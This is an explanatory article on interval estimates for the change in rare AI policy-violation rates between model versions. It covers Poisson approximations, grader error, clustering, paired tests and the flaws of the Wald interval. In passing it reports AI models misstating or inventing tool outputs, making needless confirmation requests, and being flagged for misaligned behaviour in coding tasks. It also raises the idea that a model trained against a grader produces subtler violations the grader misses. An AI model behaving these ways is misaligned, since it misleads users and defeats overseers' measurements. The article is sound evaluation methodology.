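# Interval estimates for the change between two small violation rates across AI model versions

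## Two small rates and the change between them

A violation rate is the probability that a response from an AI model breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on harassing content or on falsely claiming to have finished a task. The rate is defined for a specific set of prompts, such as a random sample of what users type, and a specific grader, usually a second model that reads each response and marks any that break the rule as violations. For recent models on ordinary traffic, the rates tend to be tiny. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, gives 99.9534% as the share of outputs that will not violate the company's harassment policy, which means about 4.7 violations in 10,000 responses.

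One main use of such rates is to compare versions. A new version can improve on one rule and get worse on another, and a developer would like to know this before users find out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI now makes this comparison. It takes a large random sample of past conversations with the old version, cuts each one off before the model's reply, has the new version write that reply, and grades the result. The paper also reports rates measured in live traffic, which give an idea of how far rates move between versions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, replies in which the model misstated or invented the output of its tools rose from 65 to about 207 per 100,000, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to about 18.

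When rates are this small, even large samples contain few violations, so chance alone can change the observed rate by a large proportion. Suppose the old version produced 12 violations in 10,000 responses and the new version produced 4, a drop of two thirds. If both versions had the same true rate of 8 per 10,000, two samples of this size would still give counts at least 8 apart in about 6% of comparisons. A developer who tracks twenty rules with rates like that should expect about one such gap per release even if no true rate has changed. An interval estimate puts a range around the observed change to account for this chance variation.

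### How much a small count can vary

The usual starting point is the binomial model. Each response is a trial that comes out as a violation with probability p, independently of the others, and the number of violations X in n responses then follows

P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x).

Some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to a violation. The binomial model still holds so long as each response answers a fresh prompt picked at random, because p is then the average violation probability over all the prompts. Several responses to the same prompt would break the independence that the model assumes. Each version has its own binomial, with probability p_old or p_new and a sample size, n_old or n_new, that the evaluator fixes in advance. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) uses the same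 set-up to compare two groups of patients.

A binomial count has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). With p around one in a thousand, 1 − p is 0.999 and drops out for practical purposes, and so does much else in the formula. Write λ for the expected number of violations, np, and let n grow while λ stays put. The factor n!/(n − x)! comes to nearly n^x, which cancels the n^x in p^x = λ^x / n^x, and (1 − λ/n)^(n − x) tends to e^(−λ). What remains is the Poisson distribution,

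P(X = x) = e^(−λ) · λ^x / x!,

in which n no longer appears on its own. The approximation is very good at these rates. A version with a true rate of 4 per 10,000 produces exactly 4 violations in 10,000 responses with probability 0.1954 under either formula.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, λ, so its standard deviation is √λ. λ is unknown, but the observed count x is a reasonable estimate of it, so the standard deviation is about √x. This is about 3.5 for 12 violations and 2 for 4 violations. As a fraction of the count, the standard deviation is about 1/√x, which doesn't depend on the number of responses, n. For example, 4 violations in 10,000 responses and 4 violations in 10 million give very different rates, but each rate has a standard deviation of about half its own value.

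A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a small violation rate only because it contains more violations. For a rate of 4 per 10,000, an evaluator needs about 100 violations, and therefore about 250,000 responses, to reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to a tenth of the rate. For the same reason, a sample of a given size can't measure rates below some limit. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its own method, gives that limit as 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one violation on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

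For two independent counts, the variances add. The gap between 12 and 4 therefore has a standard deviation of √(12 + 4) = 4, and the observed gap of 8 is twice that. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour in 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and flagged the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 of the same tasks. The difference is about 7 per 10,000, slightly smaller than in the invented case. But the gap of 39 flags is nearly four times its standard deviation of √107, or about 10.3, because the counts total 107 rather than 16. This calculation treats the two runs as independent, which is only roughly true when they share their tasks.

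A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula for ratios. It combines two counts, k₁ and k₂, into an effective count of 1/(1/k₁ + 1/k₂), and the variance of the logarithm of the ratio is inversely proportional to that number. The formula does not use sample sizes. The Astra comparison has an effective count of 23, while counts of 12 and 4 give an effective count of 3. The effective count can never exceed the smaller of the two counts, so even unlimited data from the old version would only raise that 3 to 4, the number of violations observed in the new version.

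### Two ways to state the change

The rate ratio is the new rate divided by the old one, (x_new / n_new) ÷ (x_old / n_old), where x_new and x_old are the violation counts. The rate difference is the new rate minus the old one. Medical statisticians call these the relative risk and the risk difference. A fall from 12 to 4 per 10,000 gives a ratio of 0.33 and a difference of −8 per 10,000.

The new version is a third as prone to violations as the old one, and this ratio would be the same for a fall from 120 to 40. The difference can be used to estimate how many violations the change will prevent. At a million responses a day, a difference of 8 per 10,000 means 800 fewer violations every day, provided that the day's traffic resembles the prompts in the sample.

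The ratio and the difference can rank changes in opposite orders. In the live traffic that Williams and colleagues measured, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 to 110.2. The change in extremist content is much larger as a ratio (more than 5, against 1.24) but smaller as a difference (about 4 more violations per 100,000, against more than 21).

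Whether a developer should worry more about the ratio or the absolute change depends on how bad each violation is, and no statistical method can settle that. Williams and colleagues lean towards ratios, arguing that a large multiplicative error materially changes how much of a given harm to expect. OpenAI has also argued from the absolute level. Its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol pointed to 40% more sexual content than with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI judged that the overall risk was not materially different, noting that the rate had risen only from 0.05% to 0.07%. Both approaches seem defensible, but a reader needs both the relative and absolute changes to choose between them, because a 40% increase could mean 2 more violations in 10,000 responses or 200.

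A difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 both mean that the violation rate did not change. With small counts, though, an interval for the difference can exclude 0 while an interval for the ratio includes 1.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in "95% confidence interval" describes the method that produced the interval. If an evaluator drew fresh samples from the same two versions many times and calculated an interval each time, coverage would be the share of those intervals that contained the true value. The nominal level is the method's stated coverage, here 95%, and its actual coverage can differ.

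Coverage can be calculated exactly from the probability model, without running the repetitions. Fagerland and colleagues fix the true rates, go through every pair of counts that could occur, and add up the probabilities of the pairs whose interval contains the true value. The same method works for a single rate. With a true rate of 4 per 10,000 and a sample of 10,000, the expected count is 4. The textbook interval for a count x, which is x ± 1.96√x, contains 4 when x is from 2 to 10. The Poisson probability of a count in that range is 0.906, so the coverage is about 91%. Statisticians call an interval liberal if its coverage is below the nominal level and conservative if it is above. An exact interval uses the probability distribution of the counts to keep coverage from ever falling below the nominal level, and it is often conservative as a result.

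Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a similar shortfall in simulated evaluations of 100 questions, where nominal 95% intervals from the textbook formula covered the true value 92.5% of the time. They advise that the formula works well once a benchmark has thousands of questions. This advice is sound for accuracy scores in the middle of the range, but it would mislead for rare violations, because the formula is reliable only when the number of violations is large. For this purpose, 10,000 responses with 4 violations are still a small sample.

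The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of intervals that would contain the true ratio if the sampling and calculation were repeated many times. The true ratio is a fixed number, so any particular interval either contains it or does not. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people often misread a confidence interval as a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, which describes a credible interval instead. Credible intervals come from a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each rate before the data come in, and combines it with the counts to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, which is probably closer to what most people want to know. However, it depends partly on the prior, which can have a large effect when there are only 4 violations, or none. Credible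 intervals have a coverage too, and Bowyer and colleagues judge both kinds of interval by it.

Confidence intervals also have a close relation to significance tests. Pick a candidate value for the ratio, and test at the 5% level whether the data are compatible with it. Do this for every possible value, keep the ones that the test does not reject, and the result is a 95% confidence interval. It excludes "no change" exactly when the test rejects "no change". This holds only for an interval and a test that match, in method and in level. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI screened changes with Fisher's exact test, which works from exact probabilities of the counts, and set the threshold at 10%. A 10% test goes with a 90% interval, which is shorter than a 95% one, so a change could pass that screen and still leave "no change" inside a 95% interval. (A reader who has only the published rates, without the counts,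 cannot redo the test at 5%.)

An interval for the change is more useful than a test of "no change", because a test that fails to reject doesn't show how large a change is still consistent with the data.

### Examples A and B

Two invented comparisons serve from here on. The first is the one already used above.

| | Old version | New version | Rate ratio | Rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 12 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.33 | −8 per 10,000 |
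| Example B | 5 in 5,000 | 0 in 5,000 | 0 | −10 per 10,000 |

Whether Examples A and B show that the new version is better depends on which interval is used. The Wald interval for the difference, which is the textbook formula applied to two rates, runs from −15.8 to −0.2 per 10,000 in Example A and from −18.8 to −1.2 in Example B. Both exclude zero, which would suggest that the new version is better. The exact conditional interval for the ratio, which is based on the new version's share of all the violations, runs from 0.08 to 1.10 in Example A and from 0 to 1.09 in Example B. Both contain 1, so no change remains possible. But the interval for Example A also allows a fall of more than 90%, so it is far from evidence that nothing changed.

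The arithmetic is correct on both sides. The gap in Example A is 2.0 standard deviations and the textbook cut-off is 1.96, so small differences in how a method approximates the probabilities, or in how strictly it maintains its coverage, are enough to change the conclusion. The sections on the individual methods explain how each one reaches its answer.

Medicine has long had the same problem. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of a trial of epinephrine in children whose hearts had stopped. After 24 hours, 7 of 34 children on the standard dose were alive, compared with 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the doses were equally good) of 0.054, while two other accepted tests give 0.028 and 0.030. At the usual 5% threshold, whether the trial counted as evidence against the high dose depended on which test the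 analyst ran.

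## Getting two counts that can be compared

An interval for the change between two versions accounts for random variation in which prompts and responses are sampled, but not for differences in the prompt set, settings or grader between the two counts. When the counts are as small as 12 and 4, a minor difference of that kind can produce the whole gap. An evaluator therefore needs to rerun the old version with the same prompt set, settings and grader as the new one, instead of copying its count from an earlier report.

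Changing a model's settings can change its violation rate substantially, even when the weights are identical. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to the open model Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off and then on. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The rate also depends on the prompts, the sampling settings and the grader, and Latif and colleagues caution that absolute rates from different graders are not interchangeable. Evaluators also need a rule for missing answers, because a reasoning model sometimes returns no final answer. Counting these cases as harmless makes whichever version fails to answer more often look safer. Latif and colleagues exclude them from the rate for final answers and recommend reporting how often the model returned an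 answer.

Repeating a run exactly still gives somewhat different responses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same command twice on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, and 1.3% of about 25,000 benchmark answers flipped between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, up to 2.8% flipped. The flips largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. Rare violations probably flip less often, because the model got only 42% of the benchmark answers right and many were presumably close calls. But at a rate of 1.3%, 130 of 10,000 responses would flip, and Example A depends on a gap of 8.

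Published comparisons often omit the counts and intervals a reader needs to judge them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) compares that model with Gemini 3 Pro on automated safety tests. It lists changes of +0.10% for text, +0.11% for multilingual prompts and −0.33% for prompts with images, without counts or intervals. A change of 0.10 percentage points is one response in a test of 1,000 prompts but 100 responses in a test of 100,000, which could be far more than chance would produce. It is also unclear whether a positive change is an improvement. The card describes the figures as changes in performance but labels the two increases "non-egregious", which suggests that they are increases in violations. Google DeepMind's later card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), labels the same rows "lower is better" and lists changes of +1.17 and −0.48 percentage points for text and multilingual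 prompts, again without counts or intervals.

In both cards, Google DeepMind warns that it has improved its evaluations, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Readers therefore can't add up the changes from successive cards to track a violation rate over several versions. Google DeepMind also reviewed flagged content by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about the models, but it means the automated figures partly measure the grader's mistakes.

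### Errors by the grader

A grader can miss a real violation, and it can mark a harmless response as a violation. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real violations that it marks. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it marks. If p is now the true violation rate, as a careful human reader would judge it, then

observed rate = Se · p + f · (1 − p).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same relation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect. They show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − Se), and too low when it is above that. A grader that misses 20% of violations and wrongly marks 5 in 10,000 harmless responses would overstate any true violation rate below about 25 per 10,000. When violations are rare, nearly all responses are harmless, so even a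 tiny false-positive rate can add more to the count than a large share of misses removes.

The two kinds of error affect the ratio and the difference in opposite ways. The table shows the formula applied to Example A, assuming that 12 and 4 are the true counts and that the grader makes the same errors on both versions.

| Grader | Old version | New version | Rate ratio | Difference per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
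| No errors | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | −8 |
| Misses half of all violations | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | −4 |
| 5 false positives per 10,000 | 17 | 9 | 0.53 | −8 |
| 100 false positives per 10,000 | 112 | 104 | 0.93 | −7.9 |

Missed violations multiply both rates by the sensitivity, Se, which shrinks the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged. False positives add nearly the same amount to both rates, so they pull the ratio towards 1 and have little effect on the difference. The observed difference is (Se − f) · (p_new − p_old), where f is the false-positive rate, so an f of 5 per 10,000 shrinks the difference by only 0.05%.

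False positives still add noise to the difference. With counts of 17 and 9, the gap of 8 has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.1, instead of 4. The Wald interval for the difference then runs from −18.0 to 2.0 per 10,000 and now includes zero.

Medical researchers know this pattern from databases that record diagnoses imperfectly. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example in which the true rates are 10% and 5%, a ratio of 2, but a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% reduce the observed ratio to 1.46. In the simulations of *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, missing the same share of cases in both groups, with no false positives, distorted the odds ratio (close to the rate ratio when events are rare) by 1% to 3%. A false-positive rate of 1% always moved it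 towards no effect, by 8% to 38%.

A false-positive rate of 1% is realistic for AI graders. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten models that screen prompts for harmful requests. The most permissive, Meta's LlamaGuard family, wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of harmless prompts. This is only a rough guide, because screening prompts is a different task from grading responses. The last row of the table shows that a grader with a 1% false-positive rate would almost completely hide a two-thirds fall in the violation rate.

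All of this assumes equal grader error rates on both versions, which may be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 12 per 10,000 in both versions, but the new version's violations are subtler, so the grader catches 90% of the old version's violations and only 30% of the new version's. The expected counts per 10,000 are then 10.8 and 3.6, and the ratio is again 0.33, although the true rate hasn't changed. Training a new version against the same grader, or a similar one, could plausibly have this effect.

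A grader's quality can differ this much depending on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarised a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is 1 − f. A perfect grader scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when grading one model's answers and 0.18 when grading another's.

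If Se and f are known, the formula can be solved for a corrected rate, (observed rate − f) / (Se − f), called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee and colleagues estimate Se and f from human-labelled responses and build an interval that includes the uncertainty in both. This takes many labels when violations are rare. If f is 5 per 10,000, an estimate from 1,000 harmless responses has a standard error of 7 per 10,000, which is larger than f itself. Labelling responses from only one of the two models saves effort but assumes that Se and f are the same for both. In Fiedler's biology case, a correction of this kind favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

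It takes less work to have a person read only the responses that the grader marked as violations, without knowing which version wrote each one. In the third row of the table, this means reading 26 responses, and it removes almost all the false positives. The review must cover both versions, because removing false positives only from the new version's count would make that version look better than it is. The grader's misses remain, but they don't change the ratio if the grader misses the same share of violations in both versions.

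Reviewing marked responses can't help when there are none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed transaction agent and marked nothing in one batch. Correcting that batch's count for sensitivity doesn't help, since zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero. The paper concludes that only independent human labels can bound the true rate. The new version in Example B has the same problem if its grader's sensitivity is unknown.

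### Several responses to one prompt

Good prompts are often scarce, but responses are easy to generate, so an evaluator may sample ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts and treat the result as 10,000 trials. The binomial model assumes that trials are independent, and these are not, because responses to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together.

Let k be the number of responses per prompt and ρ the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Each response has variance p(1 − p), and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρ · p(1 − p). The number of violations from one prompt then has variance

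k · p(1 − p) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of this variance to the variance of k independent responses. With 10 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 10,000 responses then carry as much information as 2,700 independent ones, and standard errors grow by a factor of √3.7, or 1.9. If both versions in Example A had this design effect, the Wald interval for the difference would widen from (−15.8, −0.2) to (−23.1, 7.1) per 10,000.

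The correlation ρ can be 0.3 even when only about one response in a thousand is a violation. Suppose that 4 prompts in every 1,000 lead to a violation 30% of the time, and that the others never do. The overall rate is then 12 per 10,000, as in the old version of Example A, and ρ is almost exactly 0.3. In general, if all violations come from a few vulnerable prompts, ρ is roughly the violation probability on those prompts. Most of the chance variation then comes from how many vulnerable prompts the sample contains. A sample of 1,000 prompts contains 4 on average but could easily contain 2 or 6, and asking each prompt ten times does not reduce this variation.

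Every simple interval is too short in this situation, including the exact ones. They all treat the 12 violations as 12 independent events, when the violations may reflect only four prompts. An exact interval is exact for the binomial or Poisson distribution, and a clustered count follows neither. (This assumes that the prompts stand in for a larger population, such as user traffic. An evaluator who cares only about these particular 1,000 prompts has no chance variation from the choice of prompts, and the simple intervals are then, if anything, too long.)

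The best remedy is to take one response per prompt, as Latif and colleagues did when they audited a range of models. This makes the design effect 1. For a given number of responses, more prompts are better than more responses per prompt whenever ρ is above zero. If ρ is 0.3, even unlimited responses to 1,000 prompts would give no more information than about 3,300 independent responses (1,000 / 0.3). Near-copies of a prompt, such as one template with different names filled in, count as the same prompt.

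If the evaluator already has repeated responses to each prompt, they can use a clustered standard error, treating each prompt as a cluster. Bowyer and colleagues' formula adds a term for every pair of responses within a cluster. For rare violations, this reduces to replacing the number of violations in the variance with the sum of the squares of each prompt's violation count. If the 12 violations came from four prompts, with 5, 4, 2 and 1 each, the sum is 25 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 46. The standard deviation of the count is then about 6.8, compared with 3.5 for 12 independent violations.

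Another option, the cluster bootstrap, is to resample whole prompts. It draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this to AI-written reviews of 82 scientific papers by resampling papers. In each of the 10,000 rounds it also draws new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so the interval accounts for both clustering and grader error.

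Resampling works poorly with few events, because it can only reuse the violations that were observed. If the new version's 4 violations came from 2 of 1,000 prompts, about 13.5% of the resamples would contain neither prompt. The ratio is 0 in those resamples, so the lower limit of the interval is 0 whatever the true ratio is. In Example B, every resample of the new version has no violations, so the method would estimate its rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

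A hierarchical model can handle both repeated responses and small counts. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, each prompt has its own violation probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d. The correlation ρ equals 1/(d + 1), so ρ = 0.3 corresponds to d ≈ 2.3. The analysis estimates θ and d together and gives a credible interval for θ. In their simulations of small clustered samples, only this model kept its coverage. But when four prompts supply all the violations, the data contain little information about d, so the prior for d will considerably affect the interval's length.

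### Both versions on the same prompts

Running both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison fair and produces paired responses. Some prompts may be hard for both versions, and a paired analysis can remove the variation these prompts cause. The analysis requires the number of prompts on which both versions failed, in addition to the two totals. Suppose this number is 3 in Example A.

| | New version: violation | New version: no violation |
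|---|---|---|
| Old version: violation | 3 | 9 |
| Old version: no violation | 1 | 9,987 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one version failed. Here the old version alone failed on 9 prompts and the new version alone failed on 1, for a total of 10. If the two versions have the same violation rate, either one is equally likely to be the version that failed on a discordant prompt, like a coin toss. The probability of 1 or fewer heads in 10 tosses is (1 + 10) / 1,024, or 0.0107. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.021.

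Without the pairing, the corresponding exact test treats each of the 16 violations as equally likely to come from either version and computes the probability that 4 or fewer come from the new one. The two-sided p-value is 0.077. Whether the change is significant at the 5% level therefore depends on the pairing, which can't be recovered from the totals of 12 and 4.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided form of McNemar's test to check whether a compressed model has become worse than the original. This halves the p-value when the change is in the expected direction, and it is legitimate if the evaluator fixes the direction in advance. They also point out that prompts on which the versions agree add work but no evidence about the direction of the change. In Example A, the versions agree on 9,990 of the 10,000 prompts. A developer could avoid most of that work by testing only prompts that are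 likely to cause violations, but the rates would then no longer describe ordinary traffic.

Pairing usually helps less with rare violations than with ordinary accuracy scores. Kübler and colleagues consider two versions that both score about 50% and disagree on about 10% of questions. Pairing then cuts the variance of the difference to a fifth. For rare violations, the variance of the difference in counts is roughly the number of discordant prompts, which is x_old + x_new minus twice the number of prompts that failed in both versions. The overlap can't exceed the smaller count. In Example A it could be anything from 0 to 4, so pairing can at most halve the variance, from 16 to 8. The p-value depends on the overlap as follows:

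| Prompts that failed in both versions | Discordant prompts (old only, new only) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 4 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 11, 3 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 10, 2 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 9, 1 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 8, 0 | 0.008 |

With no overlap, the paired and unpaired tests are identical. If the two versions failed independently, the expected overlap would be 10,000 × 0.0012 × 0.0004, or about 0.005 prompts. A larger overlap occurs only if certain prompts are especially likely to make both versions fail. This is plausible for deliberately difficult prompts, but less so for ordinary traffic with one response per prompt. In Example B, the new version had no violations, so there is no overlap and pairing does not help.

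Readers cannot tell from the two counts alone which row of the table applies, so developers who run both versions on the same prompts should also publish the overlap.

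## Intervals for the difference, and why the standard one fails

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval for the difference between two rates. It takes the observed difference and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side:

(p̂_new − p̂_old) ± 1.96 · √[ p̂_new(1 − p̂_new)/n_new + p̂_old(1 − p̂_old)/n_old ],

where p̂_new and p̂_old are the observed violation rates, x_new/n_new and x_old/n_old. With rare violations and two samples of the same size n, the formula reduces to

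[(x_new − x_old) ± 1.96 · √(x_new + x_old)] / n.

In Example A this is −8 ± 1.96 · √16, the interval of −15.8 to −0.2 per 10,000 given earlier.

The true standard error depends on the true rates, which are unknown, so the Wald formula uses the observed rates instead. Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, argues that how a method handles this unknown quantity accounts for almost all of the problem's difficulty and almost all of the difference between competing methods. Using the observed rates does little harm when there are hundreds of violations, but when there are only a few, the estimated standard error is imprecise and systematically wrong.

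### Zero width and impossible limits

If neither version has any violations, both observed rates are 0, the standard error is 0, and the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this means the two versions certainly have the same violation rate. The problem starts before the counts reach zero because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, intervals of this kind shrink towards zero width as the observed rate approaches 0 or 1.

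Example B is a partial case. The new version had no violations, so it adds nothing to the standard error, and all of the interval's width comes from the old version's 5 violations. The resulting interval, −18.8 to −1.2 per 10,000, is the same one an evaluator would get if they knew that the new version never breaks the rule.

Bootstrap intervals have the same fault. In Example B, the middle 95% of resamples have between 1 and 10 violations from the old version and always 0 from the new one, so the bootstrap interval for the difference is −20 to −2 per 10,000. This makes the evidence of an improvement look clearer than it is. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a paper on language models that reproduce their training text, warns that such an interval does not establish that the risk is zero. If no attack succeeds on 998 text sequences, the bootstrap interval has zero width,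 while an exact interval allows a success rate of up to 0.37%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding one or two invented successes and the same number of invented failures to the data before resampling. Adding one of each to both versions in Example B moves the upper limit from −2 to 0. In Anglin's simulations, the Wald interval and the ordinary bootstrap were the least accurate methods, and adding the invented data helped. But the simulations of independent data used 10 to 250 observations and true rates from 50% to 95%, so they are only indirect evidence about rare violations.

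Wald limits can also fall outside the possible range, which is common when developers report a separate interval for each version. For a single count x, the lower limit x − 1.96√x is negative when x is 1, 2 or 3. This hardly matters for the difference, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

Some published safety results have intervals with impossible limits. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% (± 0.15%) of harmful requests about child safety, a range that extends to 100.05%. Three earlier models, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored 100% with no margin of error. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 refused 0.12% (± 0.15%) of harmless requests on the same topic, a range that extends below zero.

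Neither card explains alongside these tables how Anthropic calculated the margins, so they may not be Wald intervals. One result allows a rough check. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% (± 0.66%) on 300 harmful election-related prompts, which corresponds to one violation, and the Wald formula gives ± 0.65% for one violation in 300. Whatever the formula, the table makes the models with perfect scores look as if they have no uncertainty, although a single violation would have given them a margin.

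### Coverage below 95%

The most serious fault is harder to see, because it affects intervals that look perfectly normal. Suppose that the true rates are 2 per 1,000 for the old version and 1 per 1,000 for the new one, and that an evaluator grades 1,000 responses from each. The true difference is −1 per 1,000. The interval contains −1 for every pair of counts with

|x_new − x_old + 1| ≤ 1.96 · √(x_new + x_old).

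The probabilities of these pairs add up to 0.857, so the coverage is about 86% instead of 95%.

Nearly all the misses occur when the old version has no violations. If x_old is 0, the condition becomes x_new + 1 ≤ 1.96√x_new. No count satisfies this, because x_new + 1 is never smaller than 2√x_new, so the interval always misses. This case has probability e^(−2), or 13.5%. All other samples together add less than 1 percentage point to the miss rate.

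Coverage can also jump when the true rates change slightly. If the old version has 0 violations and the new version has 1, the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 per 1,000 and just misses the true difference of −1. If the old version's true rate were 1.95 per 1,000 instead of 2, the interval for these counts would contain the true difference, and coverage would rise from 86% to 90%. An evaluator doesn't know the true rates precisely enough to tell which coverage applies.

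The same calculation for other expected counts shows where the Wald interval fails. If the interval had 95% coverage and balanced errors, each of the last two columns would be 2.5%.

| Expected violations (old, new) | Coverage | Interval entirely above the true difference | Interval entirely below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2, 1 | 85.7% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| 4, 2 | 94.6% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
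| 12, 4 | 94.7% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

The interval is conservative when the two versions have the same violation rate, as in the first row, but it fails when the new version is better. In the last row, which has the rates of Example A, overall coverage is close to 95%, but the interval is about twice as likely to lie entirely above the true difference as entirely below it. An interval that lies above the true difference understates the improvement.

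This happens because the estimate and its standard error depend on the same counts. If the old version has unusually few violations by chance, the estimated improvement and its standard error are both too small, so the interval doesn't include the true value. If the old version has unusually many, both are too large, and the wider interval usually still includes the true value.

The Wald formula underestimates the variance on average, but by far too little to explain coverage of 86%. Mohammed shows that, with equal samples, its estimate averages 1 − 1/n times the true variance, which is a bias of 0.1% with 1,000 responses. In *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, Agresti and Caffo (2000) attribute the poor coverage to centering the interval exactly on the estimate. They do not think the interval is simply too short, since it tends to be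 too long for moderate rates.

A large sample is not enough to avoid the problem. Agresti and Caffo cite earlier work showing that the Wald interval for a single rate needs 646 observations before its coverage stays at 94% or higher when the rate is 10%, and 7,963 when the rate is 1%. The expected numbers of events at those sample sizes are about 65 and 80. If a rate of 1 in 1,000 also needs about 80 expected events, the evaluator would have to grade about 80,000 responses.

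### Yates's correction

An old repair for the Wald interval is the continuity correction of the statistician Frank Yates. It deals with the fact that counts move in whole steps, whereas the normal distribution behind the figure 1.96 is continuous. The area under a normal curve up to 4.5 is usually a better approximation to the probability of 4 or fewer violations than the area up to 4. Yates's correction therefore makes the interval longer at each end by half a step for each sample:

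½ · (1/n_new + 1/n_old).

For Example A this is 1 per 10,000, and the interval becomes −16.8 to 0.8.

The correction brings the normal approximation closer to an exact test, as intended. In Example A, the corrected test of "no change" reduces the gap from 8 violations to 7 and divides it by the standard error of 4, which gives a p-value of 0.080. The exact test in the previous section gives 0.077, and the uncorrected test gives 0.046.

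But Yates's correction addresses rounding, which is not the main fault of the Wald interval. The standard error still comes from the observed rates, and the interval is still symmetric around the observed difference. In Example A, the score interval, described at the end of this section, runs from −17.4 to −0.2. The Wald interval is 1.6 too short at the lower end by comparison, and about right at the upper end. Yates's correction extends the interval by 1 at each end, which is too little at the lower end and unnecessary at the upper end.

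The correction also prevents zero width, but the interval can still be narrow. When neither version has any violations, the corrected interval runs from −1/n to 1/n, or −1 to 1 per 1,000 for samples of 1,000. Yet a version with a true rate of 2 per 1,000 has no violations in 13.5% of such samples.

With true rates of 2 and 1 per 1,000, Yates's interval has 99.7% coverage, but only because the true difference of −1 per 1,000 lies exactly on the edge of the interval for two zero counts. If the old version's true rate rises to 2.05 per 1,000, that interval no longer includes the true difference, and coverage falls to about 95%. Fagerland and colleagues leave the correction out of their main comparison because it is generally too conservative, even with large samples.

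### Agresti and Caffo's interval

Agresti and Caffo wanted a method that students could calculate by hand. They add one violation and one harmless response to each sample, then apply the Wald formula to the new counts. In Example A, the counts become 13 in 10,002 and 5 in 10,002. The standard error rises from √16 to about √18, and the interval is −16.3 to 0.3 per 10,000.

The idea comes from the Wilson interval, a better interval for a single rate. Its midpoint is close to the observed rate after adding two successes and two failures. To compare two rates, Agresti and Caffo add one success and one failure to each sample. This greatly improves coverage for ordinary rates. With 10 observations in each sample and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, coverage was below 93% in 88% of cases for the Wald interval, but in only 1% of cases for the adjusted interval.

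However, rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 are almost never as low as 1 in 1,000, and the method is least efficient when violations are rare. Agresti and Caffo note that it can be very conservative when both rates are close to 0. When the true rates are 2 and 1 per 1,000 and each version gives 1,000 responses, its intervals contain the true difference 99.6% of the time, so they are longer than they need to be.

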